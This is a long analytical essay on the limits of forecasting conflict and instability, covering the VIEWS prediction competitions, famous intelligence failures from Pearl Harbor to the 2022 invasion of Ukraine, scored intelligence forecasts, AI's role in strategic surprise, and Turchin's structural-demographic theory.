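In an earlier VIEWS competition, research teams predicted how the number of conflict deaths would change. Most of their models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that combining the entries produced a significantly better forecast than the average individual forecast.

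*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the next competition, which drew 24 entries from 13 teams. This time the teams had to give a probability for each possible number of deaths. A single number can hide the most important risk, since an average forecast of ten deaths may include a small chance of a thousand.

The main score compares a forecast's whole probability distribution with the number of deaths recorded. Lower scores are better, and if the forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute difference between that number and the recorded deaths. The table shows how some simple rules would have scored when forecasting monthly deaths per country.

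| Rule | Average score, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 |
| The last known month repeats itself | 158.2 |
| Draw at random from all countries' past 20 years | 56.2 |
| Draw from the same country's past 12 months | 49.4 |

A rule that forecast peace everywhere beat one that assumed the last known month would repeat. The second rule's average was much worse because of 2023, when it scored 679. Its forecasts for that year used data only up to October 2022, just before a truce in Ethiopia's Tigray war, so it probably carried that war's death toll into every month of 2023.

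A few wars largely determine these scores. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a deep-learning model against VIEWS, reports that 77 countries had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as any other country.

The teams also forecast a period that had not yet happened, from July 2024 to June 2025. Their entries included transformers (the type of neural network behind modern chatbots), models that used news reports and models that searched for recurring patterns. In February 2025, before the period ended, PRIO reported that the rule of drawing on the past 12 months was leading the rankings for both countries and smaller areas. Two fairly traditional statistical models were close behind at country level. For smaller areas, a combination of decision-tree models, described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025),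 came next. The organisers had added the leading rule after the competition began, though one team's entry already used the same idea.

This rule cannot predict new wars in peaceful countries, because it assigns no chance of war to a country that has had twelve months without conflict deaths. It can still lead the rankings because most peaceful countries stay peaceful and most of the error comes from wars already under way. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether complex models can foresee new wars.

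VIEWS's public forecast for 2026 has a similar limitation. In late 2025, PRIO (2025) published the ten countries where VIEWS expected the most battle deaths, and all ten already had armed conflicts. The table compares the three highest forecasts with the deaths recorded in 2025 up to that point.

| Country or territory | Recorded in 2025 so far | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
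| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 |

The VIEWS forecasts allow for the chance that a war will end, and PRIO warns that they tend to be too low. They can also change quickly; the figure for Sudan had more than doubled in a month. Nobody can give the 2026 forecast a final score until Uppsala completes its count for the year. VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries for 2024 and six for 2023. To judge those results, one would need to know how many countries repeating the previous year's top ten would have got right.

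### Newer models and the weakness of common indicators

Some complex models beat VIEWS on particular tasks. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) treats the spread of fighting across a map over time as a three-dimensional shape. Its model searches records going back to 1989 for similar shapes, even if they were larger or unfolded more slowly, and bases its forecast on what happened next. It predicted deaths more accurately than VIEWS in Africa and the Middle East over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. On the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, for example, 7 map squares had more than seven deaths each. VIEWS had forecast 19 such squares, and Schincariol's model had forecast 8.

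The model covers only areas with deaths in the previous year, so it too leaves out the hard problem of predicting violence where there has been none recently. VIEWS was also at a disadvantage, because its designers had tuned it for forecasts up to three years ahead. Schincariol chose a six-month horizon partly because a year is probably too far ahead to predict reliably how fighting will move.

Better methods may achieve little if the inputs contain little information. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues, 2025) grouped violent events in Africa into 5,659 chains of related fighting and described each with 22 indicators, including income, population, roads, rainfall and ethnic groups. The chains fell into three clear types, which the paper calls major unrest, local conflict, and sporadic and spillover events.

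Knowing a conflict's type barely helped to predict how large it would become. Kushwaha and colleagues measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A conflict's size had about 1.3 bits of uncertainty, and knowing its type removed less than 0.1 bits. A machine-learning model that used the indicators directly did only a little better. The study did not test whether the same indicators can predict where conflicts start.

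Kushwaha and colleagues think progress will probably depend more on finding new kinds of data than on getting more out of the usual ones. News text is one candidate, and *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) uses it to build numerical profiles of the actors in a conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) describes a system by Wood and Joshi that gives language models regional reporting, including articles in Arabic. Mueller and Rauh's corpus, by contrast, comes from three English-language newspapers and two news aggregators.

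### Raleigh's case for warning

Clionadh Raleigh, who heads the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, thinks researchers should stop pretending they can predict conflict accurately. In ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals* (April 2025), Raleigh distinguishes prediction, which looks one to thirty years ahead and often concerns new wars, from warning, which relies on well-evidenced short-term patterns.

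Raleigh claims that nobody has ever predicted anything surprising about conflict, and calls trying to get the timing right "a fool's errand". For almost thirty years, for example, people kept predicting that Zimbabwe's president Robert Mugabe was about to die or lose power. Raleigh also argues that no model could improve on a casual observer's guess that India and Pakistan would soon fight, as they did that May. Planners would find it more useful to know where India would attack and what response Pakistan would consider sufficient. Raleigh suspects that leaders like long-range predictions because they distract from not knowing what will happen next week.

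Mueller and Rauh's news model ranked long-peaceful countries by risk much better than chance, which counts against the claim that models never foresee anything surprising. However, a good ranking is far from a confident forecast of a particular war. The VIEWS team claims less than Raleigh's criticism suggests. Håvard Hegre, who leads the team, describes its figures as "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties" and recommends using them to decide where to direct attention and resources.

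The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since ACLED has its own forecasting model, the Conflict Alert System. Warnings are also forecasts, even when they cover only the next few weeks. Unless someone records them and counts the false alarms, nobody can know whether they work better than the models Raleigh criticises. Raleigh's objection is strongest on the questions planners most need answered. For example, a forecast of next year's battle deaths does not show how an opponent would respond to an attack.

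### Missing data or a real limit?

Some of these failures clearly come from missing data. Outbreaks in long-peaceful countries were almost unpredictable with a model that used only past violence, but became partly predictable once Mueller and Rauh added news coverage. Late and revised statistics are also a data problem, as are errors in the records of violence, which are compiled largely from news reports that are often vague about where people died. Errors in the official count would lower the score of even a perfect forecast.

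Machine-learning systems also have few past cases to learn from. The Task Force had only 117 usable onsets, and a computer looking for patterns in so few cases can easily find false ones. This limits current methods more than forecasting itself, because a forecaster who understood why the cases happened might need fewer of them.

The Task Force model's later decline is harder to classify. If the causes of instability change, more records from earlier decades may not help. But someone who noticed the change early could adjust their forecasts, so the decline does not show that the later events were unpredictable.

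Timing is the best candidate for a real limit on prediction. The Task Force model could identify vulnerable countries years ahead, but not the year when trouble would start. That information may have existed somewhere in some cases and not in others, but models that use public data can't tell a plot already under way from a killing nobody has yet planned. To find out how much of the error is irreducible, researchers would have to compare the same forecasts with and without secret information. Kushwaha and colleagues mention a system in Afghanistan that seems to have succeeded using open sources and human intelligence, but its developers published too few details to show whether it would work elsewhere.

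## What do strategic surprises and failed warnings show?

Intelligence services still miss wars and revolutions, even though they have intercepted messages, satellite photographs and spies' reports that public forecasting models lack. These failures don't by themselves show that the events were unpredictable even with secret information, because services also fail when they don't collect the right information, when analysts misread what they have, and when leaders ignore a correct warning. A better forecaster could have avoided the misreading. Missing information is a real limit on prediction only if nobody could have collected it. When leaders ignored a correct warning, the prediction itself had succeeded.

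### Wohlstetter and Betts

In 1941 American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves correctly. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the US naval base in Hawaii, still took the Americans by surprise. Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, explained the failure by distinguishing signals, the reports that pointed to the real attack, from the surrounding "noise" of incomplete and conflicting reports. As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target, and earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't win.

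The reports that mattered are easy to pick out after an attack. On Wohlstetter's account, the Americans had much of the information they needed before Pearl Harbor but misread it, and collecting more would also have brought in more noise. Better reasoning helps sort ambiguous reports, so her explanation doesn't imply that the attack was unpredictable.

Betts was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganisation can prevent major intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay and most remedies create new problems. For example, analysts who always assume the worst will miss fewer attacks but raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. Betts blamed leaders more than analysts, since leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

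Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. These claims are compatible, because any one failure might have been preventable even if preventing all of them was impossible. But if accurate signals always exist, some of the uncertainty before each surprise was reducible. Several of the causes of failure Betts identifies, such as leaders' lack of time and their attachment to old beliefs, are also limits of human governments rather than of prediction.

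### Jervis on the fall of the Shah

The CIA was slow to see that Iran's ruler, the Shah, might lose power in the revolution of 1978–79, and it asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out why. In *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, Devlin and Jervis (1979) found that the agency's forecast was wrong and that its analysts had overlooked signs of serious trouble. They found it much harder to say whether the analysts had been unreasonable, given what they knew at the time.

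The CIA's analysts knew very little about Iran before the revolution. Jervis (2010) recalls in *Why Intelligence Fails* that the agency had two political analysts working on the country, and that almost no Americans there spoke good Farsi. Cassettes of speeches by the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, circulated freely in Iran, but only one reached the analysts. In November 1977 a CIA summary described the Shah as "in good health". He had been treated for cancer for some years, and as far as Jervis could tell, his French doctors had not told even their own government.

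The analysts expected the Shah to use massive force if the unrest became dangerous and the opposition to split. Almost nothing short of the regime's near-collapse could have proved either belief wrong. Until then, the Shah's restraint seemed to show that the situation was under control. Jervis suspects that the Shah's illness helps explain this restraint. The Shah wanted his son to rule after him, and a bloody crackdown would have left the son dependent on the army.

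Jervis concludes that better analysis would have made the CIA less certain but would not have changed its basic judgment. Less certainty could still have improved the forecast a lot. If a forecaster raises the chance of the Shah's fall from 5% to 25% and he then falls, the Brier penalty drops from 0.90 to 0.56. But a government told the chance is 25% may still plan for the Shah to survive.

The outcome of the Iranian revolution depended on what millions of Iranians would do, which depended in turn on what they expected each other to do. Pearl Harbor involved a plan that a spy could have stolen, but the revolution had none, and even Khomeini misjudged some of what happened. The revolution is therefore better evidence than Pearl Harbor for a real limit on prediction, although analysts could have reduced some of the uncertainty here too. Jervis thinks that talking to ordinary demonstrators might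 have revealed how widely and deeply people hated the Shah. American diplomats outside Tehran, who mixed with more of society, did send better reports.

### Yom Kippur, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Their presidents had agreed on the date weeks earlier. Israeli intelligence could see troops massing on both fronts, but Egypt presented its build-up as an exercise. Israel's analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight alone.

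Betts attributes the failure largely to officials who disregarded warning signs because they trusted finished intelligence reports that war was unlikely. A year later, in the Cyprus crisis, American leaders instead paid too much attention to the latest raw reports. No simple rule about which kind of report to trust would have prevented both failures.

An earlier false alarm made matters worse. Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger in May seriously, but no attack came. According to Betts, Elazar lost so much credibility as a result that he couldn't persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

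Late on 5 October a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day. Israel began a full call-up of its reserves only on the morning of 6 October, hours before the attack. Preparations for the attack had been visible for days, but Israel's leaders got convincing evidence of its date less than a day before it began.

### 7 October 2023

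Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault from Gaza more than a year before Hamas carried one out. The plan, which the Israelis code-named "Jericho Wall", closely resembled the eventual attack but gave no date. Officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan, but a superior dismissed the concern. The night before the attack, Israeli security chiefs discussed unusual activity in Gaza but did not order a general alert.

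Israel therefore had unusually good information about what Hamas might do, but misjudged whether Hamas could do it and whether it would try. Very few people knew the date, so an outsider might have predicted the type of attack long before anyone could have predicted the day.

This account may change because Israel is still waiting for a state commission of inquiry. Critics fear that evidence will disappear in the meantime, Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* Roni Numa, a retired general who is investigating the failures, blames a reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Herzi Halevi, who led the army at the time, has called the attack a preventable failure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*. How much the political leaders knew is still in dispute. On the third anniversary,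 The Irish Times' *Netanyahu faces fresh scrutiny over pre-October 7th warnings* (2026) described new reports of warnings as a threat to the prime minister's election campaign.

### Ukraine, 2022

American and British intelligence predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, dates their clear warnings to late October 2021, four months before the attack. In November, President Joe Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to warn Vladimir Putin against invading. The US and Britain also warned Ukraine and their European allies, most of whom did not believe them.

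Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprint of a *Guardian* investigation based on more than 100 interviews, describes both the intelligence success before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the disbelief that met it. According to NDTV, many European officials could not accept that a full-scale war might happen in Europe in the 21st century. *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren't believed about Ukraine*, by Bayoumi, argues that the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war had also damaged American credibility. Like Elazar, the Americans were right but were hurt by an earlier mistake. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had not packed an emergency suitcase when the missiles began to fall on 24 February.

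Those who doubted that Russia would try to conquer Ukraine had a serious argument. French military intelligence thought Russia's losses would be too great for Putin to try. The losses did turn out to be enormous, but Putin tried anyway. Analysts who assume that an opponent will see the situation as clearly as they do will fail to predict the opponent's mistakes. The Americans misjudged Japan in 1941 in the same way.

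The agencies that foresaw the invasion wrongly expected Russia to win quickly. *How Western intelligence agencies helped Vladimir Putin* argues that this belief is why the West initially failed to send Ukraine the weapons it needed. Putin had already formed his intentions, so spies could look for them in military preparations and among the few people who knew them, but the course of the war depended on decisions that nobody had yet made. Better information would still have prevented some of the error by revealing weaknesses in the Russian army.

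### What the planner knows

The attacks on Pearl Harbor, Israel and Ukraine surprised most of the people they were aimed at, but the planners knew about them in advance, so the victims' uncertainty about whether and when an attack would come was at least partly reducible. Jervis describes intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job, since intentions may exist in only a few heads and can change quickly. An attacker can also deliberately make an attack harder to predict. And even a perfect spy could not have discovered Putin's decision to invade Ukraine before he made it.

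A successful surprise attack shows that the defender failed to predict something and that the attacker exploited this failure. The fact that nobody predicted an event is therefore a poor reason to think that nobody could have planned it. If unpredictability mostly affects the defender, it helps a strategist on the attacking side.

However, the planner's advantage doesn't last long. Betts, quoted in FAS (2007), compares the work of soldiers and intelligence officers to Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player can see the opponent's pieces or moves. The attacker knows its own first move but has to guess the reply. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor but lost the war. Putin knew when the invasion of Ukraine would begin but badly misjudged how Ukraine would respond.

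### The forecasts that did not become famous

Books about intelligence failures can't show how often intelligence fails. Jervis says of his own work that a study of failures alone cannot show whether the same habits of thought were also present in successes. He and Devlin wanted the CIA to study its false alarms and correct forecasts as well. Some successes are hard to recognise because an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may call off the attack, making a correct warning look false.

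Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit. Fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa made the forecasts between 2005 and 2011. They gave each one a numerical probability, which the finished reports left out. Two experts from outside the unit then checked what had happened.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. That still left about 90 misses, enough for a long list of intelligence failures. Their AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.94 overall and 0.91 on the harder questions. Accuracy was about the same for forecasts of up to six months and those of six months to about a year.

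To see where the accuracy came from, Mandel and Barnes split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = variation in outcomes − resolution + calibration error

The variation in outcomes is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. The table applies the same formula to Ana, Bram and Cleo, the hypothetical forecasters who predicted the fall of ten governments.

| Forecaster | Variation in outcomes | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
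|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Bram | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Cleo | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Canadian analysts | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.074 |

The Canadian forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 / 0.240), compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's first study. The Canadians were also too cautious, unlike Tetlock's overconfident experts. A formula that made the Canadian probabilities more extreme reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 points to 4.2. This would have lowered the Canadians' Brier score to about 0.06, although Mandel and Barnes tuned the formula on the same forecasts.

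These results do not show that secret information made politics nearly four times as predictable. Tetlock gave his experts their questions, while the Canadian analysts wrote their own and could focus on ones they thought they could answer. They could also phrase a forecast as something happening or not happening, so the outcomes could split fairly evenly between "yes" and "no" even if most of the questions were easy.

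A forecaster can also have a high success rate and still miss the most important events. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of having been wrong only twice. That is a success rate of about 96%, slightly better than the Canadians', but the two misses were the world wars.

Mandel and Barnes tested some of these worries. They had left out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and forecasts without numbers, but including either group raised the Brier score only to 0.09 or 0.10. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and found no evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' success. The most prominent judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest.

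The first study shows that professionals can often predict political events up to a year ahead. But it left out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the 3,881 judgments in the original reports, so it doesn't show how well professionals can advise a planner.

### Will AI end surprise?

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in the Lawfare article *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that AI systems will often lack the data they need, because targets such as North Korea are hard to spy on and opponents will use AI to produce convincing false information. He also expects competing AI systems to disagree with each other and closed-minded leaders to ignore good advice. Brenner holds that the same present can lead to several different futures, and that politics is harder to predict than the weather because governments react to each other, whereas carrying an umbrella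 doesn't stop the rain.

Some of Brenner's examples point to reducible errors. In 1962 the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before. Brenner expects a system trained on the past to make the same mistake. But new photographs soon revealed the missiles, so the uncertainty was reducible. A careful forecaster can also treat an unprecedented event as unlikely without ruling it out.

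An accurate forecast is less useful when leaders are closed-minded. Brenner cites President Trump's certainty in 2026 that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a classified US assessment before the war had judged it "unlikely" that Iran's opposition would take control, and had predicted that the clerical and military establishment would follow plans to preserve continuity of power if the supreme leader was killed. These were conditional forecasts about the effects of an American attack. An AI adviser could have given the same warning and been ignored too, but a leader who listened would have benefited.

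Rivalry between AI systems will probably keep surprise attacks possible, but a government with much better AI might still gain an advantage by both hiding its own plans and uncovering its opponent's. In *War and peace in the age of AI*, Sticher expects decision-makers to end up better informed despite AI-generated disinformation.

Contingency rules out certainty, but the record of scored forecasts contradicts Brenner's stronger claim that the future is not "amenable to probabilistic quantification". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and found that rounding them to match the broad verbal categories intelligence analysts use made them less accurate. Vague language can also mislead leaders. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put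 its chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting, and he accepts in his Lawfare article that even a few more hours or days of warning would be valuable. In 1973, two more days of warning would have given Israel time to call up most of its reserves.

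## Can long-run structural theories predict periods of instability?

Some of the causes of unrest are public and change slowly enough to follow for decades, whereas warning of a surprise attack usually depends on secrets. Wages, population and government debt, for example, rarely change much in a single year. Some researchers therefore think they can foresee a period of instability long before anyone could name the event that will trigger it.

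Cliodynamics, a term Peter Turchin introduced in a 2003 book, is the mathematical study of historical change. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes how researchers look for regularities in history, write them as equations, test the equations against data from many societies and revise them when they fail. The largest branch of the field, structural-demographic theory, tries to explain revolutions and civil wars.

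### Pressures and triggers

The theory began with the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who later led the Task Force study of political instability. In a 1991 book, he compared the breakdown of early modern states in England, France, Turkey and China, and argued that revolutions resemble earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a trigger releases it. In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013), Turchin gives the example of a trigger from Tunisia, where a fruit seller set himself on fire and so started the Arab Spring. Turchin thinks researchers can measure and forecast the pressure, even though such triggers may be impossible to predict.

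In seventeenth-century England, the pressure started with population growth. When workers outnumber jobs, wages fall behind the rest of the economy, and many people move to cities, where they can organise more easily. Landowners and employers keep a larger share of what the economy produces, and some commoners grow rich enough to join them. Eventually there are more elites and would-be elites than positions for them, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some who lose out turn against the system and can lead the discontented poor. Meanwhile the state runs up debts and loses the public's trust, so it gets worse at settling conflicts.

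### The Political Stress Index

Goldstone proposed combining the three pressures into one number, and Turchin revised the formula:

Political Stress Index = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Each pressure is itself a product. The table lists its parts and shows the effect of raising every part by 10%.

| Pressure | Parts multiplied together | Effect of 10% rises |
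|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | GDP per person divided by the typical wage; share of people living in cities; share aged 20 to 29 | × 1.33 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | GDP per person divided by average elite income; number of elites per government job | × 1.21 |
| State fiscal distress | Public debt divided by GDP; share of people who distrust the government | × 1.21 |
| Political Stress Index | All seven | × 1.95 |

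Turchin's index multiplies its seven parts, so a 10% rise in each nearly doubles it, whereas their average would rise by only 10%. A fall in one pressure can also offset rises in the other two. If two pressures rise by 30% and the third falls by 40%, the index barely changes (1.3 × 1.3 × 0.6 = 1.01). Turchin assumes that the pressures multiply and does not derive this from more basic principles.

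Most of the parts come from published statistics, but Turchin had no direct figures for the number of elites or their income, so the model calculates both from wages. Elite numbers grow whenever the relative wage (the wage divided by GDP per person) is below a set level. The elites then share whatever the workers don't receive:

average elite income = (1 − λ*w*) / *e*

Here *w* is the relative wage, λ is the share of the population in the labour force, and *e* is the number of elites relative to the population.

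Suppose half the population works and the relative wage falls from 1 to 0.8. The elites' share of the economy rises from 50% to 60%, so at first they get richer and have less to fight over. But low wages keep adding to their numbers. Once their numbers have grown by 50%, their average income is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, a fifth below the initial 0.5. Elite mobilisation potential is then almost 1.9 times its initial value and mass mobilisation potential 1.25 times. The 20% fall in relative wages has more than doubled the index, with no change in debt, trust, cities or the number of young people.

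### The 2010 forecast

Early in 2010, *Nature* asked several scientists what they expected of the next decade. Turchin replied that it would probably be "a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that he already had a working model and that its results for the United States scared him. He published the details in 2013. According to the model, American wages had fallen behind the economy since the late 1970s, the number of elites relative to the population had roughly tripled since 1980, and the model's index had risen very quickly after 2000.

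Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the forecast against an archive that counts political events in more than 200 countries. They used its counts up to 2018 of anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes involving more than 100). In the United States, both had been uncommon since the unrest of the late 1960s died down, but after 2010 the yearly number of each rose about tenfold. Britain followed the same pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain.

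The forecast went against the recent trend. Violent unrest in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, so anyone extrapolating would have predicted a further decline.

Turchin and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020, before the Covid-19 pandemic and the protests and riots set off by George Floyd's death at the hands of Minneapolis police. In a postscript, they accept that their theory could not have predicted the pandemic. They treat Floyd's death as a trigger and expect more triggers as long as the underlying pressures last.

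### What one success can prove

The forecast did not specify how much instability would grow, so a 50% rise would have confirmed it as much as a tenfold rise. It also included no specific event, leader or outcome. Even its dates were loose, since in *Why Unrest and Political Violence Is Predicted to Peak in the 2020s*, Turchin (2016) expected the worst to come after the decade covered by the original forecast. In June 2020, however, Chan (2020) told readers of *Time* that Turchin had predicted widespread unrest "in 2020".

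Suppose someone had given the theory an even chance of being right. If it was right, a rise in unrest was 90% likely. If it was wrong, a rise was still 50% likely, since unrest was so low in 2010 that it had little room to fall. After seeing the rise, that person should put the chance that the theory is right at:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%

These numbers are only illustrative. Five independent successes of the same kind would raise the chance to about 95%, but the five countries in the retrospective were not independent, as Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge. Before 2010, unrest had peaked at different times in each country, but then it rose in all five together. The simultaneous rise could have a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and the index leaves out influences from abroad.

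In 2010 the model also covered only the United States. The British version, *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*, which Korotayev co-wrote, came out in 2017, when most of the decade was over. In 2020 there was still no full model for France, Italy or Spain.

Counting years alone would have given the same forecast. American political violence spiked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so the next spike was due around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev mention this 50-year cycle, but they deliberately left it out of their model because it is not part of structural-demographic theory. They argue that measuring structural pressures works better than counting years. The US record from the 2010s can't show which method works better, because both predicted more unrest.

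### Measuring unrest and elites

Structural-demographic theory is mainly about revolutions and civil wars, but the retrospective counted demonstrations and riots. Turchin and Korotayev sensibly chose these measures because revolutions and purges are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s. They therefore tested a much milder claim than the theory's more interesting one about revolutions and civil wars.

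The counts rely partly on the archives of *The New York Times*, so a change in reporting could look like a change in unrest. Turchin and Korotayev compared the American riot figures with a second database and found similar broad trends. But the comparison stopped in 2010, so it can't rule out that the rise just afterward came from a change in reporting.

A more serious objection concerns how the model estimates elite numbers and income. In *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, Georgescu (2023) replaced the calculated values with American data, using the share of households with incomes above $150,000 for elite numbers and the share of national income going to the richest fifth of households for elite income. Both rose, and their effects on the index offset each other, so it stayed flat where the original climbed steeply after 2010. A version based on law students and the pay of law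 graduates was also mostly flat. The model's other main variables explained only about 18% of the variation in American demonstrations.

In 2013, Turchin checked the calculated number of elites against some data. The share of American households worth more than $1 million, adjusted for inflation, rose from 2.9% in 1983 to 6.3% in 2007. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives rose by 54% between 2000 and 2010, although most of that increase came in the 2010 election, and the number fell in 2012.

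Georgescu's measures are also questionable. He counts a fifth of all households as elite, which is very broad, and he uses yearly protest counts, which depend on triggers that the theory doesn't try to predict. Still, the index either rises sharply or stays flat depending on who counts as elite, so the 2010 forecast may have been right for the wrong reasons. Georgescu accepts that evidence from pre-industrial societies supports the theory.

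In *Political Stress Index of Poland*, Stachowiak and Pasek (2025) calculated the size of the elite from wages, as Turchin does. The resulting index soared in the 1970s and 1980s and peaked as communism fell, which looks like a striking success, but the same calculation put 93% of Poles in the elite in the 1990s. The results also depended heavily on a setting for how strongly low wages increase the size of the elite, which Turchin had put at 0.002 in one place and 0.1 in another. In one comparison, making this setting 50 times larger turned a 3% rise in Polish elite numbers into a 300% rise.

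Stachowiak and Pasek suggest changing the equation so that the number of elites can never exceed the total population, and reinterpreting the "elite" variable as resentment over low wages that builds up for years. These changes might well improve the model. But if researchers can give a variable a new meaning whenever it takes an impossible value, the theory becomes very hard to refute. Stachowiak and Pasek also think the model needs revision and more testing before it stops looking like a "just-so story".

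### Few cases and doubtful cycles

Turchin and Korotayev regard history, rather than forecasts, as the main test of the theory. They list about 20 crises that researchers have studied in detail, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and report that the theory fits them well. Goldstone developed the theory on some of the same cases used to test it, but most of the later studies added new data.

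A list of crises cannot show how often the same pressures built up without a breakdown. *CRISES AVERTED*, by Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, fills part of this gap with a few societies that came under severe pressure and reformed in time. There are also fewer independent cases than the amount of data suggests. Turchin (2012) collected 1,590 violent events for *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, but the theory's long cycles last two or three centuries, so all of American history contains about one.

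Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 35 works on structural-demographic theory published since 2003. Only two were intended to test it: one by Georgescu, and a retrospective by Turchin and Korotayev, who were assessing their own work. Sixteen others applied the theory to particular cases, and most of these reported a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a bad one.

Researchers must also decide how to treat gaps in the historical record. In 2019 several founders of Seshat, a databank of past societies that much of cliodynamics relies on, reported in *Nature* that complex societies had appeared before belief in moralising gods. The paper was retracted in 2021, after other researchers showed that most of the relevant data were missing and that the team had recorded the gaps as evidence that such beliefs were absent. Standard ways of handling missing data reversed the result. The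 paper was not about revolutions, but some recent studies of structural-demographic crises use the same databank.

Historians also object that a handful of variables cannot capture what matters in history, and that coincidence leaves few regularities to find. Turchin replies that large populations can behave regularly even when individuals don't, just as the laws of thermodynamics emerge from the chaotic motion of molecules. He and Korotayev add that their cycles have no fixed length because they come from feedback between wages, elites and the state. In the interview *Why Societies Fall Apart (And Why the US May Be Next)*, Turchin acknowledges that nobody can predict the future with arbitrary accuracy.

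The comparison with molecules works well for wages and debts, which result from the combined decisions of millions of people. It works less well for the outcome of a revolution, which may depend on a few leaders or an accident.

More forecasts published in advance would help settle these arguments. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) extends its analysis to 2050, so researchers will be able to compare it with what happens.

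### What a planner could learn

If the theory is right, a planner could use it to predict that a country will be fragile for the next decade or so, and that a shock the country would once have withstood might now bring down its government. According to Turchin and Korotayev, periods of high instability usually last many years, with a median of 10 to 15. A forecast that broad could help a government decide whether reform is urgent, or an investor decide whether to build a factory. But like the instability models that governments use, the theory is little help in predicting which year the trouble will come.

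Turchin and Korotayev also think the theory can show governments which reforms would reduce the pressure. Such a conditional forecast would require the theory to be right about causes as well as timing. In his 2010 letter, Turchin advised against producing more graduates than the economy can absorb, because the surplus graduates might become frustrated elites. Georgescu blames the fall in relative wages mostly on automation and recommends wider access to education. A government that accepted the forecast would still have to choose between these opposite policies.

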